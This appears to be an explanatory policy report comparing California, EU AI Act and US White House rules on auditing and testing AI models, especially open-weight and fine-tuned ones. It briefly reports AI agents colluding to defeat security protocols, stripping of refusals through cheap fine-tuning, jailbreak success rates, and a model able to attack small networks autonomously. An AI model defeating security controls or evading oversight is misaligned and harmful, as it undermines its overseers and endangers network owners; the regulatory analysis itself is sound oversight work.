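Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) nine days after signing the auditing laws. Its preamble cites AI agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat security protocols, and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products. The order brought forward the criteria for IVOs from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027. It also moved the register's opening from 1 January 2029 to 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). A lawyers' guide on Mondaq is inconsistent about the new opening date, giving May in one place and December in another. The ban on unregistered audits still starts in 2029.

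The order also asked for recommendations on four possible changes to state law, listed in TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. Frontier companies might have to keep an IVO on site for regular audits and evaluations. IVOs might verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already file. Companies might need an emergency "kill switch", and an IVO might check that it keeps working. The definition of a critical safety incident might expand to include loss of control such as the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Under SB 53's current definition, a break-in that hurts nobody could go unreported. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier.

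Four experts advised the state, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford. Newsom released their recommendations on 18 November 2026, and they went beyond his list. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the experts propose that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. Under their proposals, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

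Most of these proposals would need new legislation. Baseline standards would address the main weakness of the Illinois audit, which is that a company can pass by following a weak framework of its own. But a baseline for "all AI companies" would need tiers. Otherwise, a three-person firm that fine-tunes a small model could face the same testing as Anthropic. The shutdown power would work on a model that its developer hosts, but not on downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

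### What an audit can say about downloaded weights

An audit of controls is most useful for an open-weight model before release. The framework must cover the developer's pre-release review of its risk assessments and safeguards. An auditor can check whether that review took place, what the internal tests found and who approved the release. Outside researchers cannot learn this from the weights.

Timing is a serious problem for open-weight models, though, because the audit is annual and looks back. Suppose an auditor finds in November that a developer skipped a promised test before releasing a model in March. A developer that hosts the model can still run the test and add a filter, but one that released the weights can only do better with its next model. Once the weights are public, the auditor can still check that the company has a process for receiving reports of misuse, but not how people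 are using the copies. An on-site verifier, as in Newsom's order, would help more with open-weight models than with hosted ones, provided that the verifier saw the test results before the release.

The original developer's audit does not cover someone else's modified copy of the model. A firm that fine-tunes the model needs its own Illinois audit only if it is a large frontier developer, as the bank in the earlier example would be under the broad reading. The bank's auditor could check the bank's tests of its version but might not have access to the original training records. In California, a start-up that fine-tunes an open model could voluntarily buy an audit. AB 1405's rule on limitations would be useful here because the auditor would have to disclose that the training records were missing. The start-up's customers would benefit only if the start-up showed them the report.

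A retailer might build an agent by connecting a hosted model to its payment system so that the model can issue refunds. The audit of the model's developer covers how that company assesses and manages catastrophic risk. It does not assess whether the retailer's agent can refund the wrong person or empty an account, because the retailer chose the tools and permissions. DLA Piper considers it uncertain whether the public audit reports will affect vendors and customers that build on the models.

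California's definition includes AI systems as well as models, so the retailer could commission an audit of its own agent. It would be a covered audit only if a state law required the controls in question, and there may be no such law for a refund agent. In that case an unregistered auditor could do the work, but none of AB 1405's protections would apply. The IVO tier looks more promising for agents, since the agency must consider how well applicants assess a system or model "in operation". The agency has until May 2027 to publish the criteria that will determine whether this includes tests with the customer's real tools.

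### The software industry's objection

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed SB 813 in a letter of 25 August. It argued that California was creating official auditors before deciding which uses of AI need an audit or what the audit should check. Audit methods differ with the type of system, the risk and the setting, so early state recognition could favour some before anyone knows which work. The group also feared that California would diverge from international standards, and wanted states to build on the more than 20 AI standards that a joint committee of two international standards bodies has already published.

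Part of the sponsors' answer is in the law, which requires the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards "to the extent practicable" and to let companies reuse reports from similar audits that meet the requirements. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes the framework as voluntary and flexible. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that industry cannot be expected to "grade its own homework". According to Ya Libnan, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed both laws, so OpenAI and its trade group took opposite sides on SB 813.

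The objection is stronger on methods than on fragmentation. An expert in child safety and an expert in cyberattacks need different skills, and a buyer might not be able to tell from a single designation which skills an auditor has. The agency could solve this by recognising each IVO for particular risks and types of system. Fragmentation is limited so far. One auditor could probably satisfy both states, because Illinois has no register and requires only general competence. The problem would grow if more states wrote their own criteria. Virginia has so far ordered only a study of IVOs, and a draft federal bill would have the national government license them.

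### How an audit affects liability

The first version of SB 813 protected developers from lawsuits much more than the final law does. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), it gave them civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. A later draft replaced immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. In the final law, the fact that an audit followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The lawyers' guide on Mondaq says the exact meaning is unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

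The Business Software Alliance warned that this clause could make voluntary audits expected in practice, because companies would buy them to defend themselves in court. The group asked for a sentence preventing plaintiffs from using the absence of an audit to prove negligence. Under the final law, failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability, but the law does not stop a plaintiff from mentioning that a company was never audited. A small company may therefore have to choose between paying for an audit, which a large company can afford, and having a weaker defence.

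The clause applies to lawsuits over the development, modification or use of AI, so a fine-tuner or the builder of an agent could rely on it too. It does not specify whose audit counts. If the retailer's refund agent caused a loss, the retailer might offer the model developer's audit as evidence, and a court would have to decide how much that audit showed about a system the auditor never saw. According to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, a separate California law, AB 316, bars businesses that developed, modified or used the AI from arguing that it acted on its own, so the retailer could not use that defence.

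## The EU AI Act and open-weight or modified models

None of the three American laws has a separate rule for open-weight models, and none settles whether a firm that fine-tunes one becomes a developer. The European Union has rules on both. Its AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under their own name.

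These duties began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission alone enforces this part of the Act, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the duties. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The duties apply wherever the developer is based. A Chinese or American developer that uploads weights for download in the EU has put the model on the market, and the developer is the provider even if another company runs the download site.

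### Three sets of duties

Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can do only a narrow job, such as transcribing speech, does not count, however much compute its training took. At least 201 models had passed the compute threshold when the guidelines came out, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

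| Duty | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
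| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect against cyberattack | No | No | Yes |

A provider must meet three conditions to qualify for the relief in the third column. The first is a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A research-only licence fails, and so does one that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The licence may require credit to the original developer. It may also include proportionate safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, such as weapons work.

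Second, the provider must not make money from access to the model. A provider fails this condition if it charges businesses while letting academics use the model free, or if it offers the model only on a website that carries advertisements. Collecting users' personal data also counts as payment, unless the provider needs the data solely for security. The provider may charge for optional support. Third, the provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations. A model can therefore be open-weight without qualifying as free and open-source under the Act.

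The Commission justifies the relief by saying that open models help research and economic growth, and that publishing so much about a model already makes it transparent. The transparency argument is only partly convincing, because the documentation that these providers may skip includes their test results, which nobody can work out from the weights. The relief also leaves the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, without an EU contact for providers based outside the EU.

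### Which models count as systemic-risk

A provider loses the relief once its model counts as systemic-risk. This happens when the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that figure or of learning that it will, which can be before training starts.

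A provider can try to rebut the presumption, for example with benchmark results showing that the model is weaker than its compute suggests. The Commission expects the level of the "most advanced" models to rise over time, so an open-weight developer well behind the leaders may have a good case. The duties apply while the Commission decides. It will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, which is sensible when users can retrain the weights.

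The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the panel has 60 independent experts. Designation matters most for distilled models, because the guidelines don't count the compute used to train the larger "parent" model. A small model that learned from a very capable one could therefore stay under the 10^25 threshold, and designation would be the practical way to bring it into the top tier.

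### What the Code asks of an open-weight provider

Providers of systemic-risk models can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out ten commitments on safety and security. A provider that does not sign the Code must show compliance in another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and may receive more requests for information.

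| Commitment | Main content | Can an open-weight provider do it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Write, follow and regularly review a plan for managing systemic risk | Unchanged |
| 2. Identifying risks | Consider weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation and any other systemic risks | Unchanged |
| 3. Analysing risks | Evaluate the model, estimate the risk and monitor the model after release | Evaluation unchanged; monitoring needs a substitute for usage logs |
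| 4. Accepting risks | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable; otherwise withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Withholding unchanged; withdrawal and recall presuppose control |
| 5. Safety measures | Use suitable safeguards, such as filters, refusal training or staged access | Filters presuppose control; other measures can substitute |
| 6. Security | Protect the weights from theft and unauthorised release | Unchanged, but ends on publication |
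| 7. Model report | Send the AI Office the test results and the reasons for release | Unchanged |
| 8. Responsibility | Give named people authority, staff and money for managing risk | Unchanged |
| 9. Serious incidents | Track, investigate and report incidents | Needs a substitute for usage logs |
| 10. Records | Keep documentation and, where necessary, publish summaries | Unchanged |

The evaluation rules suit open-weight models well. Testers must be at least as able as likely attackers to draw out a model's capabilities. Anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them, so testers would have to fine-tune them too. They must also check whether safeguards hold up under attack, and the Code gives fine-tuning as an example. Together these rules amount to a tampering test, which the American laws leave to the developer's discretion. However, the Code does not specify how much money or compute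 the simulated attacker should have, and a provider that assumes an attacker with few resources will get a reassuring result. Testers must also use the scaffolds and tools they expect users to add, which matters for agents even though the Act has no separate category for them.

The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and open-weight providers need that time before release. To withdraw a model later, they can do little more than take the files off their own page and change the licence for future users, so the decision to release has to account for everything that might go wrong afterwards. The Code requires a safety margin that covers later capability gains and the removal of safeguards, and an open-weight provider would need a wider margin than a company that can switch its model off.

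As safeguards, the provider can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, and supply filters for others to install. It can also stage the release by keeping the weights private at first and logging how people use a hosted version, though these logs show only what people do with the safeguards in place.

After publication, the provider can look for misuse in software repositories, known malware and public forums. It can also offer rewards for reported flaws and work with outside researchers. These methods reveal misuse that someone notices or talks about, but a careful attacker working offline would leave no trace for them to find.

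Incident reporting has a similar limit. Providers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts on the day the provider learns of its model's involvement so, as under the American laws, it may never start for a private copy. The Code does more than those laws to prevent this, because signatories must check police and media reports and tell modifiers and users how to report incidents. Signatories must also analyse the cause, including the inputs that people used, but only "to the best of their knowledge", which may be very little for a private copy.

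The security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model with public weights. This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than one anyone can download. But each new open-weight release also exempts every closed model that is less capable than it.

### Smaller firms and derived models

The Code reduces paperwork for small and medium-sized firms and those slightly larger. They can put less detail in their reports, and one board member can oversee systemic risk in place of a committee. They can also ask the AI Office for help with monitoring and outside evaluations. They must still meet the same standard of testing as large firms. This is reasonable because a small firm's model can be as dangerous as a large firm's, but testing is the most expensive part of the work.

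Larger savings are available for a model that resembles one already assessed. A provider may treat its model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- it foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur
- the new model scores no higher than the older one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences
- it knows of no other difference, including in the safeguards, that would materially increase the risk

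The provider then needs no outside evaluation for that risk. If the model meets the conditions for every identified risk, the provider also doesn't have to make routine six-monthly updates to the model's report. The older model must normally have been through a full assessment, with a report to the AI Office, but models on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can qualify without one. This exception is a weakness, because a new model could qualify as "safe" on the basis of an older model that nobody tested to the Code's standard.

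A firm that modifies someone else's open-weight model will find this route harder. The provider must know enough about the older model, and the Code assumes this only if the provider built that model or has all the information needed for a full assessment. Published weights are only part of that information. A version with its safeguards removed would fail the third condition anyway.

### The one-third rule

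Most modifiers do not need the Code, because they never become providers. In the Commission's view, a modifier becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative test is whether the modification used more than one third of the compute used to train the original model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that this test applies only to downstream firms. When the original provider trains its own model further, the result counts as the same model and the provider's existing duties continue.

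Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^26 operations, like the one the start-up fine-tuned in the American example. The line is

3 × 10^26 ÷ 3 = 10^26.

If the start-up now uses 10^22 operations to train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, that is one ten-thousandth of the amount that would make it a provider, so it has no duty under these rules to notify the Commission, test the new version or report incidents.

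Modifiers often don't know how much compute was used to train the original model. If they cannot reasonably find out or estimate it, their cutoff is a third of the threshold for the original model's tier. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a systemic-risk model (a third of 10^25) and about 3.3 × 10^22 for an ordinary general-purpose model. The start-up would be below both. For the model in the example, the cutoff is about 30 times lower than it would be if the modifier knew the original compute, so an original developer that keeps its compute secret can create duties for customers who make larger modifications.

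A developer that modifies an ordinary model enough to cross the threshold has to document only its own changes and training data, but a developer that does the same to a systemic-risk model takes on the full systemic-risk duties.

The main argument for the rule is certainty, because a firm needs only two numbers to work out whether it is a provider. When the guidelines came out, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, argued that this clarity would help start-ups "to innovate with confidence" (quoted in EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*). The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the high threshold spares most firms that fine-tune or adapt a model. The start-up and the bank from the American example would both know they are not providers, whereas in Illinois they would need a lawyer to determine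 their status.

The rule's division of responsibility is also defensible. The Commission puts duties on developers who heavily modify a model because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large changes will affect systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of small changes, including the removal of safeguards. The Code's fine-tuning tests are meant to measure these effects. One well-funded laboratory would then do the work once, instead of thousands of small firms repeating it.

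This division fails when the original provider has not done the compliance work. It may have ignored the Act, or it may still be within the grace period, since models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Even a careful provider can do little about a dangerous modified version that appears after release.

The stronger objection is that compute is a poor measure of danger. A firm that uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations to teach the example model more languages becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model, while the firm that removes its safeguards does not. The threshold also rises with the compute used to train the original. A firm that uses 10^25 operations for specialist biology training becomes a provider if the original took 2 × 10^25, but not if it took 3 × 10^26, although the larger model is probably more dangerous to start from. The European Commission answers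 that a larger model needs more compute to learn the same amount of new data, so a relative threshold treats modifiers equally. That is fair for changes in general ability, but removing refusals takes little compute at any size.

The rule also leaves the same gap just below the threshold as the American laws do. If a firm adds 2 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 9 × 10^24, the total passes 10^25, but the firm does not become a provider under the indicative test because it added less than a third of the original compute.

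The Commission has some room to act in such cases, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying question is whether the change was significant, including for systemic risk. The Commission could argue that a company selling a version without safeguards has made such a change. But the FAQ says firms become providers "specifically" when they pass one third, and a company that relied on this would have strong grounds to object. A second published test, for changes that deliberately remove safeguards or add dangerous training data, would be fairer and would still not affect ordinary fine-tuners. It would probably not reach hobbyists, because the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

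A firm can even become a provider without changing the model. If a developer's terms clearly exclude distribution in the EU, and a firm builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, the guidelines treat that firm as the model's provider. A small company could therefore have to evaluate a systemic-risk model it had no part in training, and report incidents involving it.

### How much testing EU law can justify

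The AI Office cannot demand unlimited testing, even from the largest companies. Under the principle of proportionality, which binds EU institutions, a measure must be suitable for its aim, it must be no more burdensome than an equally effective alternative, and its burdens must not clearly outweigh its benefits. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply these three requirements to tests of AI models in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work at the AI Office but write in a personal capacity.

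They consider an evaluation suitable if it gives the regulator enough information about a specific risk. It should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful differences in performance, relate closely to the harm in question and follow sound measurement practice. To decide whether it is necessary, the regulator compares it with other tests, considering both the resources it takes and how far it intrudes on the provider's business. If two tests are equally informative, the regulator may require only the less burdensome one. Finally, the regulator weighs that burden against the value of the information, given the model's risk and the provider's size.

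Their example is an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of the three tests they compare, shows the model the code that contains planted flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but one that passes may still be harmless. BountyBench is more realistic and covers more of the attack, but takes more work to set up. CyberGym uses the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to cost the most. A regulator could begin with HonestCyberEval and require the other two only if its results, or other signs of risk, called for them.

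This approach would save small providers money, but it needs care with open-weight models. A low score on a cheap test is reassuring only if the test reflects the version of the model attackers will have. If they can fine-tune the model, the test should include some fine-tuning, which makes it more expensive.

Proportionality can also support either lighter or more demanding tests for a small open-weight developer. Mougan and colleagues would take the provider's limited capacity into account, but they also list open-source availability among the early signs that could guide the choice of test. They think the regulator should consider how far a provider's constraints are self-inflicted, so lack of time would be a weak excuse for a firm that chose a rushed release date. They propose no formula for weighing these factors and accept that the final choice involves a value judgement. EU law's precautionary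 principle favours more testing while the risk remains uncertain. Because an open-weight release cannot be reversed, that principle seems to deserve extra weight, even when the developer is small.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require safety measures and, in serious cases, make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", and it has few staff for anything more ambitious. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) puts the staff of its evaluation unit at 36.

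An official said in March 2026 that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The Mondaq article describes two sets of requests. One, on safety and security, including outside evaluations and monitoring after release, went to some of the most advanced developers. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed training-data summaries or joined the informal dialogues. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*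 (2026) instead links the figure of more than 30 to safety and security, and reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) focused on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leading models are closed.

The Commission has not named the companies that received its requests, but it seems likely that at least one of them publishes weights, since several leading Chinese developers do. The Commission's list of the Code's signatories includes Mistral AI, a French developer of open-weight models, but not Alibaba or DeepSeek. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The AI Office can download and test these companies' open models without using its power to demand access.

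## The White House testing programme that left out open-weight models

The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model for testing, whereas the US government asks developers to volunteer theirs. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave several agencies 60 days to design a testing programme for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Two months later, officials reportedly told companies that the programme would leave out open-weight models.

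### What the order provides for

The order calls for a classified benchmarking process that measures how well AI models can carry out cyber operations and sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models reach that level.

The order also calls for a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, then give the government access to it for up to 30 days. Finally, the developer can work with the government to choose "trusted partners" that will receive the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

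The 30 days come before the release to these partners, and so before any public release. That timetable suits a company that releases a closed model in stages. A developer that publishes its weights on the first day has no trusted-partner stage, though it could add one, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3.

The order does not mention open weights and defines a covered frontier model by its cyber capability alone, so an open-weight model could qualify. But the testing section states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance for the "publication, release, or distribution" of models, so officials could not use it to stop a developer from publishing weights. Because the section covers only cyber capability, a model that helps with biological weapons but does not qualify on cyber capability falls outside the programme, whether it is open or closed.

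Developers will find it hard to predict or contest a designation. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, points out that the benchmark is classified, the order defines no standard for designation, and the government shares results only "as appropriate", with no deadline.

### What officials said and what unnamed sources said

The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). At a conference in Las Vegas, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, which had a "tremendous role". He also argued that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours of completion. His quoted remarks do not mention an exemption.

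News of the exemption came from unnamed people describing a closed White House meeting on 4 August. Officials had invited staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to a Reuters report relayed in 聯合新聞網's *美AI新框架！「開放權重模型」免安全測試 陸企模型也適用*. Three news organisations reported the exemption with different emphases:

- Bloomberg stressed Chinese developers, in a story republished as The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.
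- The Wall Street Journal stressed American ones. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, wrote that only makers of closed US models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities were to submit them.
- POLITICO singled out no country. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, wrote that the policy would not apply to open-source or open-weight models.

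These accounts are compatible. If Ramkumar's version is right, the programme leaves out every open-weight model, wherever its developer is based, as well as closed models from outside the United States. The reports' agreement makes the exemption likely, although their sources may have been in the same room and so may not be independent. The White House, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had no immediate comment, according to NDTV Profit's *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests*.

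*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans at the time to release the framework. The White House does not appear to have published the text since, or to have announced any change to the exemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the administration had explained the rules to only a few companies. This matters most for smaller developers, which cannot check whether they are covered by rules they have never seen. Even the invited companies may be unsure whether the rules cover them. Ramkumar's sources said that the companies and the White House could interpret "state-of-the-art" differently, and that Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might fall outside the programme.

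In September, Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary White House accord. It is unclear whether the accord covers open-weight models. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) notes that the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies. A signatory that applied the accord to its open-weight models would therefore face no known check on its compliance.

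### The case for leaving open models out

The administration has not publicly defended the exemption, so its reasons have to be inferred, partly from Cairncross's general remarks and partly from the market. The best-documented reason is support for American open models. Chinese open-weight models are popular with American companies, largely because they are cheap. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises a congressional report on this dependence. On OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, 60% of American usage in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, the small unit of text by which providers charge. A review that delayed American open releases could push more customers towards Chinese models.

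Cairncross's warning about slow rules is a weaker explanation for leaving out open-weight models. He was criticising mandatory regulation, and this programme is voluntary for everyone. If testing is quick enough for OpenAI's closed models, it should also be quick enough for an open-weight model of similar ability.

A voluntary American scheme has little influence over Chinese developers, who have no obvious reason to give the NSA an unreleased model. If only American open-weight developers took part, they would accept a delay that their Chinese competitors avoided. These are sensible reasons not to depend on Chinese cooperation, but they do not explain why the programme excludes an American developer such as Meta.

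MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that lobbying also helped keep open-weight models out of the programme. Some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models, and Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association campaigned against the idea. MacCarthy agrees that banning open models would be a mistake, but thinks the campaign went too far in producing an exemption from safety review.

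### Why the method of release is a poor test of risk

MacCarthy argues that a company should have to reduce its model's risks whether or not it publishes the weights, which is a separate business decision. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 is closed, but Meta plans to release the weights of version 1.2. A rule based on how models are released could require testing for version 1.1 and exempt version 1.2, even if version 1.2 were more capable.

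The rule can also treat a modified model differently from the one it was built on. Anysphere, the company behind the Cursor coding tool, built its own proprietary model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. On Ramkumar's account of the rule, Kimi K2.5 is exempt from review, but Anysphere's version would face one if it had state-of-the-art cyber capabilities, because it is a closed American model.

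Since a developer cannot recall published weights, a test before release is also worth more for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

The order's benchmark measures what a model can do in cyber operations, and that result matters more when the model's refusals can be removed, because anyone could then use its full capability. This is a better answer than MacCarthy's to the usual objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, for instance by fine-tuning them. That answer is weak because a company that hosts the fine-tuning can watch for abuse and stop it.

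### How far behind open models are

The exemption has little effect if open-weight models are too weak to qualify anyway. Estimates of how far they lag behind the frontier depend on the model and the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured only cyber skills, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, combined cyber with software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

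| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Similar to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Similar to Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Similar to Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
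| CAISI, five domains | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Similar to GPT-5 | About 8 months |

AISI's headline estimate, published in July 2026, is 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. For the short tasks, AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 problems, ranging in difficulty from technically trained novice to expert level. It gave each model ten runs at the simulated attack, a 32-step intrusion into a corporate network of about 20 machines that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

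AISI says it probably underestimated the open models' abilities slightly, because it made no special effort to draw them out fully. It gives less weight to the network results because it has few such tests, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI also says the results do not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

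CAISI's estimate uses a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The probability *p* that a model solves a task depends on the gap between the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then puts ability on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were higher by a factor of about

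3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5.

On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. But an attacker may not need the best model available, only one that is good enough for the target. An attacker can also make up for a lower success rate with more attempts. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one run with the closed model cost as much as about 70 with the open one. More attempts would not help, however, with a step that the weaker model can never complete.

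Whether the lag justifies the exemption depends on how the NSA sets its threshold. If "state-of-the-art" means close to the best current model, open-weight models will stay below the threshold for as long as they trail, however dangerous they become. The exemption would then change almost nothing, because the moving threshold would already exclude them. If the threshold is a fixed level of capability, open-weight models would reach it some months after the first closed models did. If the 4-to-7-month lag held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would have matched it between August and November 2026.

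One of the strongest candidates was well short of that level in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same 32-step attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. In tests on 41 real flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, K3 never achieved full control (arbitrary code execution), while the most capable models did so in 20 cases on average. But K3 completed the whole network attack in one run out of ten, so the testers concluded that it could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The preliminary assessment took place before Moonshot released the weights, so it did not test versions that users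 had altered.

### Testing published weights without permission

The US government already tests Chinese open-weight models outside the voluntary programme. The administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. In September 2025, CAISI reported on three DeepSeek models and found that the most secure of them complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released on 6 November 2025.

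CAISI did not need DeepSeek's consent to test DeepSeek V4 Pro. It ran the model on rented cloud hardware with the settings that DeepSeek recommended. It reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check its setup, then ran nine benchmarks, two of which used non-public tasks. CAISI had committed to these benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose those on which the model did badly. DeepSeek's own results put the model about two months behind the American leaders, while CAISI's put it about eight months behind.

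These tests let the government assess models from developers who will not volunteer, but they usually come too late to inform a release. CAISI published its findings on Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the weights became available to download. Moonshot offered a hosted version of Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July, which gave the two institutes time to publish their assessment on 23 July. They could warn defenders before the weights came out but had no power to delay the release.

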